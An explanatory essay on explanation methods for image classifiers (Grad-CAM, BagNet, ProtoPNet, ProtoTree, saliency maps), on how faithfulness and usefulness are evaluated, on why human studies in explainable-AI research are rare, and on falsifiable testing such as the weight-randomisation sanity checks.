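# Why interpretability methods have rarely been tested systematically, and what a falsifiable test would require

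## What explanations of image classifiers look like and how they can be evaluated

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph against every label on a fixed list and predicts the label with the highest score. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through many layers, each responding to patterns in the output of the one before. The network learns these patterns from labelled examples, so its engineers can read every number inside it and still not know why it labelled a bird a woodpecker. Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, tries to explain such predictions. It has produced many methods but far fewer tests of whether their explanations are true or help anyone.

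Suppose a classifier trained on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of pictures of 200 bird species, correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker in a photograph. Someone who asks for an explanation might want to know which part of the picture raised the score, what that part resembled, what would have to change for the label to change, or whether to trust the label at all. Explanation methods differ partly because they don't all answer the same question.

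### Explaining a finished model, or building one that explains itself

Researchers compute a post-hoc explanation for a trained model that was not built to explain itself. An interpretable-by-design model is built to let people see how it makes decisions. In *Position*, which urges the field to put foundations before new methods, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) add that such a model must be simple enough for a person to understand. They prefer these models where feasible, but concede that nobody knows how to build a large language model this way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

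The usual argument for the second kind is that its explanations are part of the computation, whereas a post-hoc method constructs an explanation afterwards. This is an advantage, but it does not prove that the explanations are faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language processing, warns that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Its example is attention, a component of language models that some researchers took to be self-explanatory, though others later found reasons to doubt this.

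Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the label on the woodpecker. A global explanation describes the whole network or a component of it, which can be as small as a single neuron. One way to explain a neuron is to generate the image that makes it respond most strongly. Research has been shifting towards what happens inside the network. Among 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% dealt with human-recognisable concepts inside models and 19% with reverse-engineering their internal computations, while 18% dealt with heatmaps and similar methods that score parts of the input. However, 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had used methods that score the input.

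### Four methods and one woodpecker

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a large study with human participants, compared four methods that together cover both kinds of model and two forms of explanation. All four give a local explanation of the woodpecker.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, is post-hoc and produces a heatmap, an overlay marking the regions said to matter for the prediction. It starts from the network's last convolutional layer. The output of that layer is a stack of small grids known as feature maps (14 by 14 cells in one common network), and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location. The method then takes three steps:

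1. For every cell of every map, compute the gradient of the woodpecker score: how much the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients across each map, so that each map gets a single weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, set negative values to zero and stretch the resulting grid over the photograph.

In symbols, the weight αₖ of map Aᵏ is the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over the map's cells, where y is the class score. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the gradients are those of one class's score, the same photograph yields a different heatmap for each species.

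The averaging in step 2 can mislead. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 2, and their gradients are 3 and −1. The first cell raises the score by 6 and the second lowers it by 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives both cells a 2, so a spot that counted against "woodpecker" shows up as evidence for it. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this flaw and proposed multiplying cell by cell instead. It also proved that the two methods give the same result for any network that ends by averaging each feature map and applying one final layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell of a map. ResNet-50, the network behind Kim and colleagues' Grad-CAM heatmaps, ends this way, so the flaw does not affect their study.

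A second worry, which does apply, is that a bright cell over the bird's head may not be bright because of the head, since each cell in the last layer can draw on a large part of the photograph. Brendel and Bethge (2019) raised this point about Grad-CAM's predecessor in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their model, BagNet, avoids the problem by computing its features from small patches, at most 33 by 33 pixels in the largest version. For each patch, it calculates the evidence for every class, which gives one heatmap per class. It then averages each heatmap over the whole image and picks the class with the highest average.

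In BagNet, the heatmap is the last stage of the computation, and nothing outside it affects the score. If a patch of barred plumage adds to the woodpecker total, the map shows by how much. However, the model ignores how the patches fit together. Brendel and Bethge remark that a picture of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Even so, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the version with 33-pixel patches had the right label among its top five in 87.6% of cases. The maps also showed that the model often recognised the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, by the fingers in front of it. The maps do not explain how each patch gets its number, which a deep network still computes. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this and restrict the word "interpretability" to the way the model combines its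 patches.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, which is also interpretable by design and explains its classifications by comparison. It learns ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a patch of a training photograph that the model uses as a typical part of a class. A convolutional network first turns the new photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each described by a few hundred numbers. The model measures the distance d between each cell and each prototype and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The score is close to zero for a distant cell and rises steeply as the match becomes exact. The model keeps only the highest score for each prototype. For each species, it then multiplies these scores by learned weights, roughly 1 for the species' own prototypes and near 0 for the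 rest, and adds them up.

In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the head of the bird in the photograph matched a stored red-bellied woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392. If both weights were exactly 1, these matches would add about 10.9 points to the species' total.

This display falls short of a full account of the decision in two ways. First, closeness in the network's internal numbers need not correspond to any likeness a person would recognise, as Brendel and Bethge point out. Second, the display leaves out evidence, because ProtoPNet's designers recommended showing only a fixed number of the highest-scoring prototypes. A reader who sees ten knows only that none of the other 1,990 scored higher than the tenth, and several middling matches for another species could in principle add up to more. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien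 and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as complete only when the facts it displays mathematically guarantee the prediction, and notes that nobody can say in advance how many prototypes that will take.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, a decision tree with one prototype at each fork. The model goes right if the photograph contains a close enough match to the prototype and left otherwise, and the end of the path gives the species. A woodpecker might pass forks for a red crown (present), a black eye stripe (absent) and a barred wing (present). In training, the model follows both branches at once and gives the right-hand one a weight of exp(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest match. After training, the tree can be hardened so that it follows only one branch at each fork, going right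 whenever this weight exceeds one half (a distance below about 0.69). The hardened tree agreed with the original on 98.7% of test images, which matters because the single path a reader sees comes from the hardened version.

The bird tree needed only about 200 prototypes and an average of 8.3 decisions per photograph. It is small enough to print in full, which makes it a global explanation as well as a local one. The published path for a white-breasted nuthatch runs through a dark tail, a contrasting eye, a white chest, a blue-grey wing and a patch of sky. The designers consider the sky, which isn't part of the bird, a bias the model learned from its training pictures, but the tree at least makes that bias visible.

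Of the three self-explaining designs, only BagNet was much less accurate on birds than the ordinary network used with Grad-CAM. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the ordinary network classified 81.0% of test photographs correctly, compared with 74.2% for BagNet, 79.9% for ProtoPNet and 81.7% for ProtoTree.

### True of the model, or helpful to the reader

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task. An explanation can have one without the other, as two heatmaps show.

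The first heatmap is the simplest. It shows, for each pixel of the photograph, how much a tiny change in that pixel would alter the woodpecker score. These values are the exact derivatives of the score, but the map tends to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, show such a map for a photograph of a gazelle, with scattered bright specks that match only roughly what a person would pick out. They could not tell whether the specks reveal how the network works or are a side effect of the measurement. For one pixel, they found that the derivative changed sharply between images that look identical to a human. A feature that matters a great deal to the score can also have a small derivative if the score has already levelled off. The map is therefore faithful in the narrow sense that it correctly measures the effect of tiny changes, but a reader can do very little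 with it.

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy was to average the maps from about fifty copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. The averaged maps look much cleaner, but it is harder to say whether they are also more accurate, since the team had no correct answer to compare them with and judged mostly by eye.

The second heatmap has the opposite fault. Guided Backpropagation computes the same derivative, except that it sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network's ReLU units (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021). The resulting heatmaps are crisp and clearly show the animal's outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues computed one for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, and then replaced all the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The heatmap did not change, although it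 had seemed to show what the network knew about juncos. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. The plain derivative and Grad-CAM did change when the weights did.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, a quality Guided Backpropagation has in abundance. They also give a hypothetical example that separates faithfulness from usefulness more sharply than either heatmap. A system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer, but it picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, and their decisions improve. The explanations are useful even though none of them gives the system's real reasons. A successful experiment with users therefore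 cannot by itself establish that an explanation is faithful.

The two aims may even conflict. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a perfectly faithful explanation would arguably be a description of the entire model, which no one could read. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because researchers have no independent record of a model's reasoning to check an explanation against. They rely on indirect automatic scores, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for language models.

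### Three levels of evaluation

The most common way of sorting evaluations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It has three levels, from the most realistic, which takes the most resources, to the one that takes the fewest.

The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which experts use the explanations in their real work. If a method is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the test is whether doctors diagnose it better with the method. In the woodpecker example, ornithologists might use the explanations to check a survey's automatic labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the benefit with that of an explanation written by another person, which is a demanding standard.

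Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so researchers can recruit lay participants and more of them. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, which mostly measures plausibility. In forward prediction, also called simulatability, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a third variant, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Kim and colleagues' study is an example of human-grounded evaluation, with nearly 1,000 online participants, most of whom were not bird experts.

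Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few prototypes a model uses or how shallow its tree is. ProtoTree uses about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, so it scores much better on the first of these measures, but that doesn't show that people understand it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. They also allow them when a method is still immature or when human experiments would be unethical.

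### What makes a claim testable

An evaluation at any level needs a specific claim to test. The claim "Grad-CAM shows where the network is looking" is too vague, because almost any heatmap could pass for confirmation. A claim is falsifiable if the researcher can state beforehand a result that would refute it. The term comes from the philosophy of science, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) is an attempt to turn such standards into concrete research practices for interpretability.

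Adebayo and colleagues tested the claim that a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The claim would be refuted if the map stayed the same after the learning was removed. The null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect that a test tries to reject, was that the map carries no information about the trained weights. The control, the comparison case that lacks the ingredient under study, was the same network with random weights. The results for Guided Backpropagation gave no grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis. The results for the plain derivative did, which shows that its map depends on the weights but not whether it describes their effect in a way anyone can use.

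Experiments with people also need a control explanation, an uninformative one shown to some of the participants, because any colourful overlay might make people more attentive or more trusting. For example, half the participants might see the heatmap for the woodpecker photograph, and the other half a heatmap from a different photograph. If the second group judges the classifier's labels just as well as the first, the experiment has found no benefit from the heatmap's content.

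## How rarely explanation methods are tested, and why

Several teams have counted how many papers on explainable AI include an experiment with people, or any systematic evaluation. For experiments with people, the main counts range from 0.7% to 29%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted and how, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing the methods used.

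### Four counts

The smallest count is in Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's *Explainable AI* (2017). They took the 23 items on the reading list of a 2017 workshop, set aside a survey from cognitive science, and checked whether the evaluation in each of the others used data on human behaviour. Seventeen papers were about explanation. Three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate, and four of the remaining 14 included tests with people. Miller and colleagues call the exercise "merely illustrative", which seems right for a sample of 14 papers.

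In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. They got 606 hits and read the main text of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few example explanations that looked reasonable, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 16 papers in seven years. Over the period, reliance on anecdotes declined and quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while user studies stayed at around one paper in five.

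The 58% is less reassuring than it looks because seventy-three papers measured only one property of their explanations. Often that property was plausibility, meaning agreement with what people already believed, rather than faithfulness.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made by far the largest count, and found the lowest rate of testing, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With help from a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A second search, for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", cut these to 253, which three people each scored by hand. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human study, and 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had one.

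The most recent count covers the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues sorted by topic. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each paper. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers. In 56%, the researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, and in 11%, to have run a user study. The team says the papers are from 2023 and 2024, but its results table also includes a 2025 conference.

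| Count | Papers counted | How the team found human studies | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 papers from a workshop reading list | Read each paper | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Read each main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explainability, three machine-learning conferences, from 2023 | Asked a language model about each paper | 11% |
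| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in any field | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |

Later papers do not always report such figures accurately. Suh and colleagues say that Miller's scan covered 23 workshop papers and found no empirical testing in any of them, but Miller's table does not show this. Nauta and colleagues cite a 2018 review as finding that 5% of papers evaluated their method and quantified the result. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) gives what appears to be the same figure as the share of 381 papers that focused on evaluation. These claims differ, because researchers can evaluate a method without making evaluation the focus of their paper.

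### Why 0.7%, 11% and 22% can all be right

The two counts differ most in which papers they include. Nauta's 312 papers all introduced a method, so all of them arguably should have included some evidence that it worked. Suh's 18,254 include any English-language paper, other than reviews and workshop papers, with "XAI" or a phrase like "explainable AI" in its title or abstract. That would include a paper by a hospital team that ran an existing heatmap method on its scans, and it's not obvious that such a team should have tested the method itself. Suh and colleagues accept that some papers, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, may not need a human study, but they expect these to be a small minority.

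Their search also misses a lot. To pass the second stage, an abstract needed "human" or "user" followed almost immediately by a word like "evaluation", "test" or "interview". "User study" and "participants" don't qualify, though they are two of the most natural ways to report an experiment with people. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched for both terms and found 97 papers with human studies in nine venues over five years. The whole of Scopus very likely holds more than 128 from a decade.

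The other two counts also suggest that Suh and colleagues missed human studies. Nauta's 22% comes to about 69 papers and Moshkovitz's 11% to about 65. The two periods don't overlap, so a handful of conferences published more human studies than Suh and colleagues found everywhere. The study by Kim and colleagues would not be among the 18,254 papers from the first search either, because its abstract mentions "human evaluation" but contains neither "XAI" nor any of the phrases that search required.

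Some abstracts don't mention their experiments. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) allowed for this when screening 8,226 records. It kept papers whose abstracts never mentioned a user study if the results implied one, for example by reporting user satisfaction, which is an inference a keyword search cannot make.

Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search underestimated the share by a factor of ten, the true figure would still be only 7%. This is a fair defence of their broader point, but an error that large would account for most of the gap between their 0.7% and the 11% at machine-learning conferences.

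The choice of venue probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, between 11% and 22%. Moshkovitz's main sample comes from three general machine-learning conferences, while Nauta's twelve also include conferences on vision, language and the web. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing, they found user studies in about 19% and 20% of them, respectively. The vision figure is doubtful because the team reports analysing 79 vision papers, but no whole number out of 79 gives the printed 19.2%, whereas 5 out of 26 does. Neither team sampled conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

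The language model may also have misread some papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. With 20 questions, that is about one check per question, and the 12% error rate is about as large as the estimated share of papers with user studies, 11%. Whether a paper reports a user study is probably easier to judge than most of the other questions, so the 11% may well be close, but it is too uncertain to be good evidence of a decline since 2020.

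Nauta's 22% is the best figure available on how researchers test a method when they first present it, although it covers papers only up to 2020. The 0.7% suggests only that few abstracts in this field mention human evaluation in a particular form of words. It does not show that 99% of explanation methods have gone untested. All four counts are of papers, so a paper that introduces a method is not counted as testing it if someone else does so five years later, as Kim and colleagues did with Grad-CAM.

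The number of studies also doesn't show how good they are. In 13 of Suh's 128 papers, the researchers did not report how many people took part. Many simply asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, or compared their method with an obviously worse one.

One narrower count suggests that the type of explanation makes little difference to how often explanations are tested with people. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, so it seems natural to test it with the people who would act on it. Yet according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), 36 of 127 works on such explanations, or 28%, included an evaluation with people.

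### How practitioners check explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who work with explanation methods. The main results cover the 34 of 43 respondents who had used post-hoc methods, so each person accounts for about three percentage points.

When asked what had been difficult, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Respondents could choose more than one answer when asked how they had checked correctness. Of all respondents, 44.1% reported comparing explanations with expert knowledge, 38.2% running sanity checks suited to their problem, 35.3% using a quantitative measure, and only 11.8% (four people) running a user study. Some 23.5% said they had not checked at all, and most of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

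The most popular check is to compare explanations with expert knowledge. This measures plausibility, so Guided Backpropagation might well pass. The check can also count against a faithful explanation, since a heatmap that experts find absurd may accurately reflect a bad classifier.

Still, 76.5% of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. This deserves some weight because people who debug models for a living may notice when a tool saves them time. But the sample is small, 70.6% of respondents worked in academia, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

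The other nine respondents used only interpretable-by-design models. Seven said the explanations had helped significantly, but three also said they did not know how to check explanation quality, so using these models evidently doesn't remove that problem.

### Why tests are rare

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, by Leavitt and Morcos, gives the fullest list of causes. The main one they identify is that researchers seldom state a hypothesis that a result could refute. The others are the seductiveness of visualisation, the failure to verify the principles behind a method, a lack of quantification, and a lack of controlled experiments with people. They base their argument on two case histories, on heatmaps and on single neurons, and don't count how often these problems occur. The last two items on their list are also closer to descriptions of the gap than to causes of it. A lack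 of quantification can't explain the shortage of user studies, because Nauta and colleagues found that quantitative evaluation became more common while user studies did not.

A picture can create a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos borrow the example of a neuron that usually responds to random noise. The image a computer generates to excite this neuron most may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like noise. Anyone who saw only the square would form a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron usually responds to.

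There is good evidence that pictures persuade the people who look at them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by an Oregon State University team that built explanation methods under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network but did not improve, and sometimes reduced, their ability to predict its output. These findings concern study participants. Researchers and reviewers may also skip tests because the pictures have persuaded them, but this is conjecture. It would explain why a third of the papers Nauta reviewed offered only examples, but so would laziness and page limits.

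The failure to verify principles is easier to document. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. The discovery was influential, but researchers later disabled the neuron and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it. The mistaken principle was that a neuron that responds to something must be important for detecting it.

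Some researchers don't evaluate interpretable-by-design models because they assume, without testing it, that the design guarantees the explanation. Nauta's and Suh's teams both found papers that gave this reason, so it is one of the few causes that researchers have stated in print about their own work. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want far more evaluation, also write that such models are faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg object that this is only a claim until someone checks it, but evidently not everyone is persuaded.

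Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem in computer vision to the lack of any independent record of what a model used, which leaves researchers with substitutes such as deleting a region of an image and measuring the change in the model's score. This lack of ground truth explains the disorder among automatic scores better than it explains the absence of tests. Researchers can build artificial data in which they know what the model must rely on. Nauta and colleagues cite 18 papers that did so, compared with about 60 that checked explanations against what a person with domain knowledge would expect. Testing whether an explanation is useful also doesn't require ground truth about the model's reasoning. An experimenter who wants to know whether a heatmap helps people catch mistakes only needs the correct label for each image.

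Only 11% of the 617 papers Moshkovitz reviewed formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. An explanation that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) asked experts to rate the importance of 12 criteria in six situations where someone might want an explanation. The ratings changed significantly with the situation but not with the type of AI application. Someone who promises only an "explainable" classifier therefore hasn't specified what would count as failure.

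But naming a goal doesn't seem to be enough to get a method tested either. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review that included papers on applications, found that many of them named trustworthiness or a similar quality as a design goal, but few tested for it with users. Vagueness is well documented and plainly makes a test harder to design, but it is unknown how many missing tests it accounts for.

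Most automatic scores were designed for heatmaps. Nauta and colleagues list six kinds of automatic test for faithfulness, along with the forms of explanation on which researchers mainly used each one. Heatmaps are listed for five of the six, and prototypes only for the test with artificial data. This shortage of tests helps explain why, as Kim and colleagues observe, designers of prototype models like ProtoPNet and ProtoTree usually measured the models' accuracy but only illustrated their interpretability with examples. It doesn't explain the lack of testing for heatmaps, which had the most tests available.

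Experiments with people take time, money and skill. The Oregon team often needed to compare thousands of parameter settings and could not show each version to users, so it invented automatic scores. It also found that participants tire quickly, which limits a study to a few categories and a few questions. Readers may then suspect that the researchers chose the cases where their method does well.

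The most direct evidence on these barriers comes from a neighbouring field. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics to rate what had kept them from doing research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Uncertainty about methods averaged 1.6 overall, but 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among those who study AI's social side. This difference supports Leavitt and Morcos's suspicion that deep-learning researchers may be uncomfortable running behavioural experiments, as does one interviewee's remark that "we try very hard to avoid humans".

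These were not explanation researchers, although Bo and colleagues treat explainable AI as a parallel case. For explainability itself, Moshkovitz and colleagues offer only what they call an anecdotal remark, that machine-learning researchers may avoid user studies because the studies are expensive and slow.

Some researchers avoid user studies on principle. Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments: participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study can penalise the method that reflects the network more closely; results are rarely replicable; and online platforms pay their workers badly. More funding would not answer the first of these objections. Nor can cost account for the missing automatic tests. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers requires no participants and little money, but Nauta and colleagues cite only five papers that did it.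 (Adebayo and colleagues had introduced the test only in 2018, two years before the period ended.)

If 77% of papers propose a method, proposing methods is presumably how researchers get published. The Oregon team says so from experience. It points out that in medicine, a drug can succeed in two rounds of small trials and fail in a large third round, and all three results appear in print. In computer science and AI, the publishing culture often discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially methods that fail, because such papers contain nothing new.

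Other evidence is less clear. Bo's respondents gave low ratings to harm to their publications (1.0) and careers (0.93), although a few interviewees described supervisors who discouraged work with human subjects. Nauta and colleagues found 49 papers that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one, and the number rose substantially in both 2019 and 2020, so conferences do accept some of this work. But Bo and colleagues asked about human-subjects research in general, while the Oregon team's complaint concerns only large studies of someone else's method that end in a negative result. Testing that complaint would require comparing how reviewers treat such studies with how they treat new methods, which none of these surveys did.

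## The view that every interpretability claim must be able to fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step and say they would prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one of equal merit. But they object when researchers stop there, for example by looking at a heatmap, getting an idea about how the network works, and reporting that idea as a finding. They want researchers to use the heatmap to form a hypothesis that an experiment could then refute, possibly using a different method.

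Interpretability researchers have a specific reason to distrust intuition. A network's internal state can have thousands of dimensions, while people are used to picturing two or three. For example, when a bell-shaped distribution has many dimensions, almost all points drawn at random from it lie in a thin shell far from the centre. This is surprising because a bell curve is highest in the middle, which suggests that the points should cluster there. With 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly every point is between 29 and 34 units from the centre.

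Leavitt and Morcos take their standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement is about reality only if it can be refuted. They think interpretability researchers too often assume without checking that a method reflects something that matters in the network, and that the examples in a paper are typical.

### One hypothesis in four versions

Leavitt and Morcos show what a refutable claim looks like by improving a bad hypothesis three times. The hypothesis is about feature-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one feature, such as curves, and weakly to others.

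The very weak version is that such neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning here. The opposite claim is just as vague, so any dispute would be about what the word means.

The weak version adds the prediction that researchers should find feature-selective neurons if feature selectivity is important. Finding none would refute the hypothesis, but the prediction is too easy to satisfy. A large network may contain some selective neurons by chance, and the hypothesis includes no threshold for how many would be more than chance. The network might also make no use of these neurons.

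The average version adds a causal intervention to test whether the network uses its selective neurons. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy on test images, accuracy should fall when researchers ablate these neurons by setting their output to zero. But ablating almost any neuron might lower accuracy slightly, so a drop doesn't by itself show that selectivity matters. Leavitt and Morcos don't state this weakness explicitly.

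The strong version predicts how much accuracy will drop and on which images. Ablating a curve-selective neuron should reduce accuracy on pictures of round objects, and ablating a more selective neuron should reduce it more. The hypothesis would be false if ablating unselective neurons reduced accuracy on those pictures just as much.

A rival explanation is that the network represents curves through a combination of many neurons, none of them especially selective. Such a combination is a direction in the space of the neurons' outputs, and researchers can set the activity along that direction to zero, much as they can silence a single neuron. If this does more damage than silencing single neurons, the rival explanation is better, so the experiment is informative whichever way it comes out.

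Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version also separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, but this seems to be a mistake. Both experiments remove something, and earlier in the paper they point out that ablating single neurons can't show sufficiency, so even the hypothesis they offer as an example could be improved.

### Heatmaps and the randomisation test

In their first case history, on heatmaps, Leavitt and Morcos rely most on a study in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version of the test, the team started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, randomising more of the network at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged.

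In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images, it did no better than chance. The team then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if a heatmap for a CT scan would look the same if the network had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

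The team compared pairs of maps mainly with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. They calculated it once with the signs of the values (some methods mark evidence against a label as negative) and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look.

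The plain derivative and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation one. One network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map for this network as for one with random weights, so a doctor using it to look for errors would have learned nothing about the model.

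Two other methods gave results that depended on whether the correlation included signs. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives over a series of images running from a blank one to the full photograph, then multiplies by each pixel's difference from the blank. With both methods, the outline of the bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, and the correlation without signs reflected this. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stayed visible because multiplying by pixel values reproduces features of the photograph regardless of what the network has learned.

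Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why a heatmap might resemble the output of an edge detector. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the derivative at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are active. The derivative is constant across a patch of plain sky, where the units are all in the same state, but changes at the edge of a wing, where some units switch on or off. The map therefore traces outlines even if the filter is random. The researchers suggest, but don't prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

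### The dispute over the test

The split result led to an early objection. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. Adebayo's own signed correlations agree. The right comparison depends on what the reader sees. If the software displays only the strength of each pixel and not its sign, the reader gets the version that fails.

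Binder and colleagues then made two objections of their own. The first is that noise scores too well. The part of SSIM that matters here is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they vary together), and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the expression is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A useless method that printed fresh static every time would beat any real one. The plain derivative looks a lot like static, so its good score may partly reflect its noisiness. But this can't excuse the methods that failed, since noise makes maps less alike.

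Their second objection could excuse them. When researchers randomise only the top of a network, the layers below still work. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group then has the larger total only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has shortcuts that carry signals past each block of layers, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either.

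This is a good argument against expecting maps to change completely at every step. It is a weaker defense of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when every weight in the network was random.

Binder's team found that two kinds of test disagree. Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), another heatmap method, scored poorly when the team randomised the model. But both clearly beat the plain derivative when the team blurred the regions each map marked as most important and measured how far the class score fell. Several members of the team had helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but they accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights. They reject it only as a way of ranking the methods that pass. They also concede that blurring is imperfect because it produces unnatural images.

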